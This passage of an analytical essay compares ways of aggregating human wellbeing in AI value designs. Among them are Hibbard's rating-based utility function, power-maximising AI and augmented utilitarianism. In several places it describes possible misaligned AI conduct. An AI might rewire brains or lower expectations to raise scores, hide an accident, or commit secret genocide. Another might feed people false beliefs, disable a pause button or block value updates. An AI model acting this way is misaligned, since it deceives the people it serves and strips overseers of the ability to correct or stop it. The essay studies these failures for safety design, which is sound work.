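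A utilitarian can accept that people are separate but deny that this makes it wrong to add up their wellbeing. Harsanyi would ask what Jones and the 701 viewers would choose if each had an equal chance of being any of the 702. If the transmitter stayed on, each would have an expected loss of 7/702 of a point and an expected gain of 7.01/702, so leaving it on would be a slightly better bet for everyone. We often accept bets like this. The philosopher Alastair Norcross points out that lower speed limits would save lives, but we put up with the extra deaths for the convenience of driving faster.

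This is a good argument about risks that might fall on anyone. But when the rescuers have to choose, Jones is already in agony rather than facing a small chance of it, and it is little comfort to him that he would once have accepted the risk. An AI that could predict how each decision would affect each person would often be in the rescuers' position, because it would know in advance who would lose.

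### Comparing claims one by one

Scanlon's alternative to utilitarianism is contractualism, on which an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. In the original version, we compare people's objections one by one. Jones objects to a principle that lets the rescuers wait because he would suffer an hour of agony, while each viewer objects to a principle that requires the rescuers to act because she would miss fifteen minutes of football. Jones's objection is much stronger than any single viewer's, and since objections don't add up, it prevails however many viewers there are.

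But sometimes the number of people ought to matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism describes a lifeguard who has time to reach only one of two rocks before the tide covers them. Five swimmers are on one rock and one is on the other. All six have the same objection to being left to drown, so comparing them one by one produces a tie, and the lifeguard should apparently toss a coin. This method gives a worse result in a case based on Parfit's work, where either one person suffers agony for a hundred years or a million people suffer it for a hundred years minus a day. The one person has the strongest objection, so the method requires the million to suffer.

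Parfit thought that the one-by-one rule also misses why we favour people like Jones. Suppose Blue faces 100 days of pain and many other people face 10 days each. We can spare Blue all her pain or spare the others all of theirs, and most of us would help Blue. Now suppose everyone faces 100 days, and we can either spare Blue all of them or spare everyone, including Blue, 10 days each. Most of us would help everyone. Blue has the most to gain in both cases, but she is worse off than the others only in the first. This suggests that we should give priority to the worst off and let claims add up, though, as we saw with the square roots, a mild priority hardly helps Jones.

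In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) calls his earlier ban on adding up claims a mistake. He argues that the swimmer alone on her rock can reject a principle of saving the five only if her reason is good enough when weighed against all of theirs. One of their reasons cancels hers and four remain, so her objection fails. In *Numbers without aggregation*, Henning also defends saving the greater number, but without adding up claims. He starts from the idea that everyone affected has a claim to a say in the decision.

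If claims can add up, Scanlon needs another way to explain why the viewers' claims don't outweigh Jones's. He argues that reasons count only when they are relevant to the decision. The television company has led people to expect an uninterrupted match, and some may have paid for it, so the company should consider how many people will be watching when it schedules maintenance. But its obligation to the viewers lapses when a man is in agony, which leaves no obligations to add up. Scanlon also thinks we don't owe it to strangers to weigh their momentary enjoyment against someone else's great pain. He has no general account of which reasons are relevant, and concedes that this is broadly a moral question.

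This would be hard to build into a machine that works with wellbeing scores. A loss of 0.01 points per viewer is the same score whether the company is planning maintenance or Jones is trapped, but the loss counts only in the first case. Programmers would have to supply the moral judgement about relevance separately.

It is also hard to say where small losses stop being relevant. It seems better for one person to lose 7 points for an hour than for two people to lose 6.3 points each, and better for two to lose 6.3 than for four to lose 5.67, and so on, with each step doubling the number of people and reducing the loss by a tenth. After 63 steps, about nine billion billion people each lose less than 0.01 points. If "better than" is transitive, this outcome is worse than leaving Jones in agony. Anyone who would free Jones however many viewers lose out must reject one of these steps or give up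 transitivity, as with the argument from mere addition.

### What people accept in experiments

People readily harm one to save several when the harms are equal. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, told participants that five mice were about to receive an electric shock, and that pressing a button would send the shock to a single mouse instead. The shocks were fake, but the participants didn't know this. According to Colman (2019), 84 per cent pressed the button, while 66 per cent of those who only imagined the choice said they would.

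*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports experiments in which 794 participants could either let two volunteers receive a real shock, painful but safe, or redirect it to a third. Bostyn explains in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality* that anyone who redirected the shock had to approach the third volunteer, make eye contact and press a button on the volunteer's shoulder. The participants' answers to hypothetical dilemmas two weeks earlier only modestly predicted what they did.

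After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice again, and about a third switched, mainly to spread the pain more fairly. A participant who first shocked the single volunteer and then let the pair be shocked caused three shocks, one for each person. Choosing the single volunteer both times would have caused two, both to the same person. Someone adding up pain scores would choose two shocks over three. Some participants also thought the pair would suffer less because they had each other, which is a reason a utilitarian could accept.

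*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) used money instead of pain. It showed 301 online participants a runaway trolley heading for up to five other people's one-dollar bonuses. They could pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it would destroy between none and five bonuses instead. Participants knew that one scenario, chosen at random, would determine real payments. Only 2.6 per cent of those with darker personality traits, such as narcissism, and 6.8 per cent of the rest ever failed to pull the lever when pulling it would have saved more bonuses than it destroyed. Almost everyone was therefore willing to take a dollar from one person to save five others a dollar each.

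These experiments are more like the lifeguard's choice than the transmitter room, because each person stands to lose about the same amount. Oregon came closer to Scanlon's case in 1990, when officials ranked medical treatments for its public insurance programme by how much benefit they produced for their cost. The draft list placed capping teeth above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, a condition that can kill. Capping a tooth cost so little that, for the price of one surgery, the small benefits to many patients added up to more than the benefit of saving one life. The public objected, and officials revised the list.

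Peter Ubel and colleagues (1996) found a similar reaction when they asked people to rate how bad various conditions were and then to choose which patients to treat. People's choices gave far more priority to severe cases than their ratings implied. They may have rated the conditions inaccurately, or been unable to imagine large numbers, as Huemer argues about the Repugnant Conclusion. But an AI that learned these ratings and added them up would make choices that the people who gave the ratings would reject.

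### Utilitarian replies

R. M. Hare argued that we should not judge a moral theory by its results in unrealistic cases like this one. In *What Is Wrong with Slavery* (1979), he imagined two islands, one with prosperous, well-treated slaves and one with free people in misery. A utilitarian might have to prefer the island with slavery. Hare, who had done forced labour as a prisoner of war, replied that real slave owners abuse their power. He concluded that our strong opposition to slavery does good in the real world, and that we shouldn't weaken it because of an imaginary case.

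This is a good reply about slavery, but the transmitter room doesn't depend on unlikely facts about human nature, since enormous television audiences are common and accidents happen. Hare's theory also gives less protection against a machine than against a person. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he described an "archangel" with unlimited knowledge, quick thinking and no bias, who can work out the best act in every case. He thought ordinary people should mostly follow simple rules because they make mistakes and favour themselves. The better an AI became at calculating, the more it would resemble the archangel and the less reason it would have, on Hare's view, to follow our rules.

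Harsanyi instead excluded antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy or malice, from the sum. If the viewers wanted to watch Jones suffer, their enjoyment wouldn't count. But they only want to see the football, and most don't know that Jones exists.

Even where Harsanyi's exclusion applies, a machine that has only wellbeing scores can't use it. Suppose the people of a town feel happier after driving out an unpopular minority. Their scores rise just as they would if the town had built a park. To apply the exclusion, the machine would need information about why each score rose and a rule for which causes to ignore. It would also have to leave out some of the wellbeing that psychologists measure, since a malicious pleasure can feel as good as any other.

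A third reply is indirect utilitarianism, on which we should follow rules and respect rights because doing so produces more wellbeing in the long run. The Stanford entry notes that many rule consequentialists, who judge acts by whether they follow the rules with the best results, think these rules would have us rescue Jones. One reason is that people need what John Stuart Mill called security, the knowledge that others won't sacrifice them whenever that would increase total wellbeing. Scanlon gives the example of a rule that transfers an organ to anyone who would gain more years of life from it. Someone who received an organ under this rule couldn't count on keeping it, because someone else might gain even more.

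Whether security outweighs the viewers' enjoyment depends on the numbers. Suppose 10,000 technicians each work 2,000 hours a year, and knowing that rescuers would always free them at once makes them feel 0.05 points better while they work. That adds up to a million points a year, enough to make up for one interruption with 100 million viewers, but not two.

A machine that calculates case by case could also get the benefits of security without rescuing anyone. The technicians feel safer because they believe in the rule, so the total is highest if they keep believing while the machine leaves Jones trapped and hides the accident. Scanlon describes a general version of this problem, which philosophers call the collapse of indirect utilitarianism. If a rule is only a means of producing wellbeing, we have no reason to follow it when breaking it would produce more. He thinks contractualism avoids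 the collapse because people have reason to want security itself.

Programmers could prevent this by giving the machine a rule it may not break, whatever the total. A utilitarian might even support such a rule, since a machine that can't hide accidents may produce better results than one that can. But the programmers would have to foresee the kinds of cases that need one.

### Victims who say they are content

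Jones's score at least shows that something is wrong, but Amartya Sen argued that people who have long been deprived may report little distress, because they have learned to take pleasure in small things and to want only what they can get. One of his examples is a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a famine. In it, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows, although widows were an especially deprived group.

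Martha Nussbaum gives another example in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Malnourished women in a village in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, had no reliable clean water but apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme taught them to see their situation as unjust. Their life satisfaction might well have fallen afterwards. A machine that maximised life satisfaction could then count informing people of their rights as a harm.

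This objection applies to theories based on desire as well as those based on happiness, because people can adapt what they want to what they have. Sen proposed looking instead at capabilities, the things a person is actually able to do and be, such as being well nourished or taking part in public life.

The more fully people adapt to deprivation, the more a measure of wellbeing understates it. The evidence on adaptation to disability is mixed. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008) estimated from British data that people recover about 30 to 50 per cent of the wellbeing they lose when they become disabled, with less recovery from severe disabilities. Richard Lucas (2007) followed 679 Germans and 272 Britons before and after they became disabled. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations and hardly recovered afterwards.

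Even partial adaptation can have a large effect on the sum. If a policy disables someone and initially lowers their score by 3 points, a 50 per cent recovery would halve the harm in later years. Adaptation might also make the benefit of a cure look smaller. But higher scores after an injury may be accurate. In Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger's 1999 study of 153 people with disabilities, 54 per cent of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. Many had found new sources of meaning or ways of managing their lives. Dismissing their answers as adaptation would mean trusting outsiders' judgment over theirs.

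People seem to adapt less to poverty. Andrew Clark, Conchita D'Ambrosio and Simone Ghislandi (2016) used data on about 54,000 people in Germany and found that life satisfaction fell when people became poor and stayed low while they remained poor. Differences between countries also suggest that people don't fully adapt to their circumstances. In the *World Happiness Report* (2024), people in Finland rated their lives at 7.7 out of 10 on average and people in Afghanistan at 1.7.

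Discrimination is also associated with lower wellbeing. Michael Schmitt and colleagues (2014) combined 328 results from more than 144,000 people and found an average correlation of −0.23 between perceived discrimination and psychological wellbeing. The correlation was stronger for disadvantaged groups (−0.24) than for advantaged ones (−0.10). These are correlations, so part of the link may exist because unhappy people notice more discrimination.

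This evidence refutes the claim that oppressed people always report being content, but it is much less informative about the people Sen had in mind. The panel studies compare the same person before and after a change, and someone born into a low caste or a strict patriarchy may never have experienced such a change. Studies of perceived discrimination also miss people who suffer discrimination but think it is normal.

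A machine that maximised reported wellbeing could exploit even a limited tendency to adapt to circumstances. If people's expectations were easier to lower than their conditions were to improve, the machine would lower them, and it would have little reason to tell contented people that others had taken something from them. Bhutan's index is harder to satisfy this way because its cut-off for schooling, for example, depends on how many years a person attended. But a government or a machine can meet such measures without giving people what they want. For this reason Nussbaum, who drew up a list of central capabilities, would guarantee people the opportunity to have what is on her list and let them decide whether to use that opportunity.

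## Bill Hibbard's utility function built from human ratings

In 2001, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed a design under which an AI could raise people's scores by lowering their expectations instead of improving their lives. He admitted this flaw in 2012 and then replaced the design with one meant to give an AI nothing to gain from altering people. He wrote the new design out in equations, so we can test with numbers how well it protects minorities.

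### Faces, voices and body language

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) argued against controlling AI with laws like Isaac Asimov's, because laws are ambiguous and a superintelligent machine could find the loopholes. He wanted to make human happiness the machine's reward instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then use this learned recognition to reward more powerful machines, which would learn whatever behaviour made people happy. Hibbard warned against using a single number such as average happiness, because an AI could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people.

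Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, asked in a draft book chapter whether such an AI would fill the galaxy with molecule-sized pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard (2006) replied in an email, *Re: Two draft papers*, that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than we do and would not be fooled by tiny pictures.

Yudkowsky gave his reasons in the essay *Magical Categories* on the website Read the Sequences. Suppose an AI is trained on photos of smiles, labelled as smiles, and of frowns, cats and boats, labelled as something else. A rule that counts a molecular smiley face as a smile fits all these examples, and so does a rule that doesn't. We reject the molecular face because we know what we want the AI to do, but the photos don't contain that information.

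Greater intelligence doesn't solve this problem. Yudkowsky (2006) wrote in his answer to the email that "The AI *is* the code", meaning that it isn't a separate reader who checks the code against what the programmers meant. A superintelligence could easily tell a drawn smile from a person's, but if its reward counts both as smiles, it has no reason to prefer the person's.

Even an AI whose concept of a smile matched ours exactly could go wrong. While it was weak, it would seem to work well, because it could get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it was powerful enough, it could fix people's faces in a permanent smile. Hibbard had revised his proposal in 2004 so that machines would keep relearning what happiness looks like from the agreement of the people around them, but Yudkowsky replied that the AI would then produce that agreement itself.

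Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, removed part of the problem by choosing long-term life satisfaction as the measure instead of smiles, since a person with a frozen smile might not be satisfied with life. But an AI could still alter people so that almost anything satisfied them. Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, accepted that his proposal had this flaw. He called the argument about smiley faces "moot", although the error he admitted is very close to Yudkowsky's point about permanent smiles.

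Nick Bostrom calls this kind of failure perverse instantiation, in which a system satisfies the literal wording of a goal in a way that the people who set the goal would reject. Any wellbeing score that people report after the AI has acted on them is vulnerable to it, because the AI could operate on someone's brain so that she sincerely rates her life at 10.

### Ratings from people as they are today

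Hibbard published his new design in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012) and explained it at greater length in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The design has to deal with the problem that an AI must be powerful to learn human values accurately, but a powerful AI is dangerous until it has learned them.

His solution is to build two agents. The first only observes the world and learns to model it, including every person in it. Separate, simpler systems talk to one person each, so that the observing agent can see how people respond without acting itself. When its model is accurate enough, the second agent uses the model to choose actions. For each possible future, it works as follows:

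1. It simulates a short stretch of that future in sight and sound.
2. A model of each person, as that person is today, explores the simulation and rates it from 0 to 1. (For young children, models of their parents or guardians answer.)
3. The same person might give different answers, so the agent averages them by probability. If Lena would answer 0.8 with a probability of 75 per cent and 0.4 with a probability of 25 per cent, her rating is 0.7.
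4. It combines everyone's ratings into one number.

The agent then chooses the action with the highest expected total of these numbers over time.

Hibbard uses models because real people could never review so many futures. He also doubts that people can write down their own values. In experiments he describes, men chose which of two photographed women they found more attractive, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photo. Many of the men then gave reasons for choosing the photo they had rejected.

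The second step protects people from tampering. Suppose the AI could either find Omar a better job or alter his brain so that he loves sitting in an empty room. The altered Omar would rate his life at 0.95. But the AI asks today's Omar, who might give the empty room 0.1 and the better job 0.7, so the AI finds him the job.

This also changes what the AI measures, because life satisfaction is a person's judgement of the life they are living, while Hibbard's rating is today's judgement of a life someone might live later. He calls the ratings subjective values that may be selfish or altruistic, but he also treats them as a measure of wellbeing when he decides how to combine them. Ratings and psychological wellbeing can differ a lot. The woman who wrongly believes that her husband adores her would report high life satisfaction, but if her model discovered the truth while exploring the simulation,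 it could give that future a low rating, which is an advantage over measuring psychological wellbeing. But people who hate a minority could give a high rating to a future without it, even if its absence would make them no happier.

Hibbard thinks keeping today's values forever would be worse than updating them, since we wouldn't want people from past centuries to run our world according to their prejudices. The AI must therefore relearn people's values regularly. But this gives it a reason to make people easier to please before the next update. An AI that cared only about today's ratings would instead have a reason to prevent the update.

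A later chapter of the book tries to solve both problems. The AI learns from experience how the whole procedure, updates included, values its actions. To discourage tampering, it compares how people before and after an action rate the same events. If an action is followed by a rise in Omar's rating of exactly the same events from 0.5 to 0.8, Omar has changed, not the events. When such changes raise the overall rating, the AI gives the action a value of 0. (The strictest version allows no increase at any later time, and the milder ones look at the average change or the trend.)

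This test makes sense for brain surgery, but it can also rule out education. If the AI teaches Omar to enjoy music, he may rate a future full of concerts more highly than before, which looks the same as tampering. The test also doesn't show whether the AI caused the change, and it doesn't correct for adaptation that happened before the AI arrived. The women in Andhra Pradesh who had come to accept dirty water might give a future with the same water a fairly good rating.

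### The list of people who count

The designers make a list of everyone alive when the AI starts to act, and only people on the list contribute ratings. Without a fixed list, the AI could raise the average by creating people who are easy to please. If ten people rate a future at 0.5, adding ten people who rate it at 0.95 would raise the average to 0.725. The fixed list prevents this but leaves future people dependent on the goodwill of those on it, as do views that count only people who already exist.

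People stay on the list after they die, with a rating of 0. Suppose Lena's rating is 0.9, Omar's 0.8 and Ruth's 0.1, for an average of 0.6. If Ruth's death removed her from the list, the average would rise to 0.85, so the AI would have a reason to kill her. Keeping her on the list at 0 lowers the average to about 0.57, a protection that Bhutan's index lacks.

Strictly, Hibbard's equations give 0 to people who are dead when the AI collects the ratings. Someone alive today can still rate a future in which she has died. Most people would presumably rate a future in which an AI had killed them very low. But if Ruth is in incurable pain, she might prefer a future in which she has died to one in which she lives on. Today's ratings could reflect that preference, while an automatic 0 would count her death as at least as bad as any life, however painful.

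The list can't stay fixed, because children are born and there may be new kinds of beings who deserve a say. Hibbard suggests that the people already on the list decide by consensus who counts as human, but he doesn't define consensus. If it means unanimity, one person could keep every newborn off the list. If a majority is enough, that majority could exclude a minority, much as Bhutan's officials classed many Lhotshampas as illegal immigrants.

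### Average, minimum or a concave function

Hibbard's equations give three ways to combine the ratings r₁, r₂, …, rₙ, and he chooses the last of them:

- the average, (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n (equation 7.11)
- the minimum, the smallest of the ratings (7.14)
- the average after applying a concave function f, (f(r₁) + f(r₂) + … + f(rₙ)) / n (7.15)

Hibbard admits there is no rigorous basis for adding different people's ratings. But if the AI couldn't combine them, it could serve only one person, who would become a dictator. Limiting everyone's ratings to the range from 0 to 1 seems fair to him, like "one person, one vote". The limit also prevents a utility monster from dominating the total.

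The comparison with voting is misleading because people who spread their ratings across the scale have more influence, as they do in WELLBY calculations. If Lena rates one future at 1 and another at 0, while Omar rates them at 0.4 and 0.6, she outweighs four people like him under the plain average. Hibbard notes that someone who gives every future the same rating has no influence.

Hibbard considers using the minimum rating because of Rawls, and in 2005 he favoured something close to it as a defence against the tyranny of the majority. He now rejects it. An AI that helped only the least satisfied person would be politically unrealistic, since even generous welfare states help other people too. If one person rates every future 0.05 and nobody else's rating is lower, nothing the AI does for anyone else can raise the minimum. If a dead person still counts as 0, the minimum can never rise above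 0, but if the dead are not counted, the AI can raise the minimum by killing the least satisfied person.

The concave function is a compromise that applies prioritarianism to the ratings. Hibbard compares it to progressive taxation and says it gives minorities some protection, which depends on the choice of f, but he doesn't choose a particular function. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, which compares his design with a book by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Hibbard (2019) calls the function "a hack" but sees no good theoretical alternative.

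### How many beneficiaries justify a victim

The protection is weak if f is the square root. A future in which most people's rating is 0.9 and a few victims' is 0.1 then scores higher than one in which everyone's is 0.6, because the square roots of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 are about 0.949, 0.775 and 0.316.

With two beneficiaries for each victim, the sums are:

- sacrifice: 2 × 0.949 + 0.316 = 2.21
- equality: 3 × 0.775 = 2.32

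With three beneficiaries for each victim, they are:

- sacrifice: 3 × 0.949 + 0.316 = 3.16
- equality: 4 × 0.775 = 3.10

So the AI refuses to sacrifice one person for two others but will do so for three. The square root raises the required number of beneficiaries by only one, since two are enough with the plain average (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.9, which is more than 3 × 0.6 = 1.8).

For any f, the sacrifice raises the total when the number of beneficiaries per victim is greater than

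(f(0.6) − f(0.1)) / (f(0.9) − f(0.6)),

which is the victim's loss divided by each beneficiary's gain. A more sharply curved function makes this number larger. One family of functions that meets Hibbard's conditions is

f(r) = (1 − e^(−ar)) / (1 − e^(−a)),

where a larger a means a sharper curve. The last column of the table shows how large a minority must be, as a share of the population, for the AI to reject sacrificing all of its members for everyone else.

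| Function | Beneficiaries needed per victim | Minority is safe if larger than |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2 | 37.5% |
| Square root | 3 | 27.5% |
| a = 5 | 15 | 6.5% |
| a = 10 | 156 | 0.64% |
| a = 20 | about 22,000 | 0.005% |

The smallest minorities have the least protection, although they often need it most. With a = 5, a minority of 10 per cent is safe from this sacrifice, but one of 5 per cent is not.

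A sharper curve also makes the AI neglect everyone who isn't badly off. With a = 20, on a scale from 0 to 1, raising one person from 0.10 to 0.11 counts for about as much as raising 4,000 people from 0.6 to 0.9. Even this function doesn't save Jones in the transmitter room. He falls from 0.7 to 0 while he waits, and an interruption would lower each viewer by 0.001. About 60 million viewers outweigh him, so the AI would leave him trapped if the audience were 100 million. Under any function that meets Hibbard's conditions, a large enough audience would outweigh Jones, because each viewer's gain is always greater than zero.

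As with the town that felt happier after driving out a minority, high ratings count in full even if they come from hatred. If nine-tenths of a country rate a future without a minority at 0.9 and a shared future at 0.6, and the minority rate them at 0.1 and 0.6, the AI would choose to remove the minority even with the square root. Hibbard acknowledges the danger of trusting collective judgement, and points out that the Nazis came to power in a democracy and that slavery survived for decades under the American constitution. He still trusts the general population more than rules that a few judges would interpret.

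### Maximising power instead of wellbeing

Another way to avoid rewarding an AI for changing people's feelings is to leave feelings out of its goal. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an AI that increases people's power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. The AI doesn't try to find out which goals people have.

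For each goal a person might have, the AI estimates the probability that they could achieve it if they tried. It squares these probabilities and adds them up to get a number X. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has an X of 1² + 1² = 2. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes, has an X of 4 × (1/2)² = 1. Squaring therefore rewards the AI for making people's options reliable. The AI also accounts for people's mistakes, so it doesn't overwhelm them with choices.

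To combine people's power at a given moment, Heitzig and Potham use a function that ranks outcomes in the same order as

−(1/X₁ + 1/X₂ + … + 1/Xₙ).

This function penalizes inequality heavily. Suppose Lena, Omar and Ruth can each choose between two certain outcomes, so each person's term is −0.5 and the total is −1.5. If Ruth has only one possible outcome left, her term falls to −1. Even if Lena gets unlimited options, her term can only rise towards 0, so her gain can never make up for Ruth's loss. Heitzig and Potham chose the function partly because it protects a person's last choice. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) includes a similar protection as an axiom, under which some losses of power to one person can't be made up by any gain to another who is equally powerful.

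But this only rules out sacrificing one person to benefit one other. If Lena and Omar each go from two options to five while Ruth loses her choice, the total is −(0.2 + 0.2 + 1) = −1.4, which is higher than −1.5. Many tiny gains can also outweigh Ruth's loss. If 5,051 people each have 100 options and get one more, their combined gain slightly exceeds her loss. So the transmitter room is a problem for adding up power too, even with a function that protects the weak much more than the square root does.

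Measuring power helps with the problem of people adapting to deprivation, because someone who has learned to be content without clean water still can't get it. This measure resembles Sen's capabilities, but Heitzig and Potham don't want to list the important ones, so every goal in the AI's model counts equally, whether it is escaping pain or reaching a particular corner of a room. A person with many options can also be miserable, and the AI would have no direct reason to care about that.

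Heitzig and Potham tested their method in a small simulated grid, where a locked door separated a human from the square the human wanted to reach. In all five training runs, the AI fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing where the human wanted to go. This is good evidence that the AI can help someone without knowing their goal, but the simulation included only one human, so it doesn't show how the method would treat a minority.

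Heitzig and Potham also expect some less welcome behaviour. The AI might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if the truth would make their own goals harder to achieve. It might disable a button that destroys or even pauses it, if it calculates that people would have more power with its help. To limit the damage from errors in the measure, they have the AI favour high-scoring actions without always choosing the highest-scoring one. They still call for independent tests, and note that in very large settings the designers could again face the question of who counts as human.

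## Augmented utilitarianism, which counts the evaluator's state of mind

Heitzig and Potham left people's feelings out of the AI's goal. Nadisha-Marie Aliman of Utrecht University and Leon Kester of TNO, a Dutch research organisation, instead proposed augmented utilitarianism, which adds the feelings of the people who judge the AI's actions to its utility function.

Aliman and Kester (2019) begin *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* with perverse instantiation. Besides Bostrom's electrodes, they cite two examples from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. An AI told to make all people happy might lobotomise everyone, or kill everyone so that nobody is unhappy. Aliman and Kester blame part of the problem on the word "happy", and think psychology offers better goals, such as Seligman's five elements (PERMA) or subjective wellbeing. A woman with electrodes in her pleasure centres would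 do badly on PERMA, because she would have plenty of positive emotion but presumably no accomplishments and few relationships.

But if she answers the PERMA questions herself, PERMA has the same weakness as life satisfaction in Hibbard's early design. An AI that can wire up her pleasure centres might also be able to convince her, falsely, that she has good friends.

### Flourishing by killing

Aliman and Kester show that a better measure of wellbeing doesn't rule out killing. The goal "make all people flourish" is trivially satisfied when there are no people. An AI could also satisfy it by committing genocide in secret until only a few people were left, all flourishing and unaware of the killing.

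Aliman and Kester's diagnosis doesn't depend on the aggregation rule, although a secret genocide, like an expulsion from Bhutan, could raise average wellbeing even if it lowered the total. They say people who write such a goal commit the "perspectival fallacy of utility assignment" by assigning utility as if they were remote observers and counting only how well people will be doing in the end. The goal's writers then judge the result perverse from the perspective of people horrified by it, but the utility function never included their horror. Aliman and Kester think the Repugnant Conclusion involves the same fallacy, because total utilitarianism adds up the wellbeing of future people and leaves out the repugnance we feel now.

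"Fallacy" is too strong a word for this. A utilitarian can consistently say that our horror at genocide is a response to how bad it is and not part of what makes it bad. The goal's obvious omission is the loss to the people who die, and a function could include that loss without counting anyone's horror. Counting the evaluators' feelings wouldn't help if the evaluators felt nothing about the victims.

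Aliman and Kester can reply that augmented utilitarianism isn't meant to explain why genocide is wrong. They present it as a non-normative framework for finding out what a society should want its machines to do, given that society's own goals. People's horror at genocide is useful evidence for that purpose.

### Judging the route as well as the result

Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, put the idea into equations. They write the classical utilitarian's function as U(s′), where s′ is the state of the world after an action. Their own is

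Uₓ(s, a, s′),

where x is the person evaluating, s is the starting state and a is the action that leads from s to s′.

Suppose a country shrinks to five million flourishing people, either because couples choose to have fewer children or because the government kills everyone else. If s′ describes only the five million, U(s′) is the same in both cases, but Uₓ can be high for the first and very low for the second.

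A utilitarian can tell these cases apart without the extra terms, because the outcome can include everything that happens along the way. Total utilitarianism counts the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, so it already counts the years that the victims lose. The objection works against a goal that counts only the survivors' wellbeing at one moment, which an engineer could easily specify by mistake, but it is weaker against utilitarianism itself.

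The evaluator is the more unusual addition. In Aliman and Kester's first equation, Uₓ depends on the evaluator's mental state while they consider the change, and that state depends on bodily signals, sensations from the surroundings and memories. Aliman and Kester base this on research in psychology and neuroscience, including Lisa Feldman Barrett's, which holds that no human judgement is free of feeling. They also use Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray's theory of dyadic morality, in which people condemn an act more strongly the more they see it as an intentional agent harming a vulnerable victim. In one of Schein and Gray's studies, how quickly people called an act immoral predicted how quickly they called it harmful.

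Aliman and Kester also give a security argument for including so many factors. If people care about something that the function leaves out, an attacker can construct two cases that differ only in that respect, such as the two ways of shrinking a country, and the function can't distinguish them.

This is a good argument for including the agent, the action and the victim in the function, but not for including everything that affects a judgement. Someone might judge a policy more harshly because she is hungry. An accurate model of her judgement would have to include her hunger, but hardly anyone would want her hunger to affect what an AI does to other people.

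### Adding up everyone's priorities

Nobody could rate every possible change in the world, so Aliman and Kester propose an approximation. People first agree on a list of factors that scientists can measure. These can be emotional, cultural, social or legal, and the designers group correlated ones into clusters C₁, C₂ and so on. Each person then decides how much each cluster matters. The AI's utility function, their equation 2, is

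U_total(s, a, s′) = Σₙ Σᵢ wₙᵢ × fₙᵢ(Cᵢ).

Here wₙᵢ is the weight that person n gives to cluster i, and each person's weights add up to 1. The function fₙᵢ describes how the person values having more of that cluster. It might be a straight line, or a concave curve if each increase matters less than the last. Aliman and Kester compare the procedure to voting, with each person dividing one vote among the clusters.

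Suppose Lena, Omar and Ruth have agreed on three factors, each measured from 0 to 1, and everyone's f is a straight line. Plan A would score 0.9 for income, 0.5 for clean air and 0.1 for protecting minority customs. Plan B would score 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8. Ruth belongs to the minority.

| | Weight on income | Weight on air | Weight on customs | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
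| Omar | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Ruth | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| Sum | | | | 1.78 | **1.96** |

The AI chooses plan B because Ruth cares so much about the difference, even though two of the three people prefer A. But if one more person with Lena's priorities joins, A scores 2.60 and B scores 2.56, so the AI switches to A and abandons Ruth's customs. The concave functions don't prevent this. Hibbard applied his to each person's overall rating, which gives extra weight to people who are badly off. Equation 2 applies each function to a single factor within a person's total, and the AI then adds up the totals.

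The majority could also win earlier, when people decide which factors go on the list. If the protection of minority customs isn't on the list, Ruth can't assign her 0.8 to that factor.

Equal votes limit a utility monster only if everyone's f has the same range, which Aliman and Kester don't require. If Lena's functions ran from 0 to 10 and everyone else's from 0 to 1, she would count about ten times as much as anyone else. Even with a common range, a digital mind allowed to take part could gain votes by copying itself, because the sum runs over all "participating entities".

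The approximation can also lose the original function's advantages, because equation 2 counts the starting state, the action and the evaluator's feelings only if something on the list measures them. If the list contained only the wellbeing of whoever is alive at the end, a secret genocide could again score well. Aliman and Kester say that designers can constrain the AI's actions with legal rules. A ban on killing would help, but it would help an ordinary utilitarian machine just as much.

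They suggest agreeing beforehand on a test of whether a function works, such as how people's wellbeing or their satisfaction with the AI changes over time. They also hope that if everyone did well on a measure like PERMA, people's moral views would become more alike and so easier to model. They offer no evidence that contented people agree about ethics. And if disagreement makes an AI harder to design, its designers have a reason to welcome it when unusual moral views disappear, including those of minorities.

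### Trying out the future in a simulation

People are often wrong about what they will enjoy, so their priorities may not match what would be good for them. Aliman and Kester therefore want people to experience possible futures before an AI brings them about, at first as films or audio stories and later in virtual reality. Equation 3 adds up how pleasant the experience is:

U_totalAS(s, a, s′) ≈ Σₙ ∫ Iₙ(t) dt.

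Iₙ(t) is how pleasant or unpleasant person n feels at time t, and the integral covers the whole simulation. If Lena feels +2 throughout a ten-minute simulation, she contributes 20.

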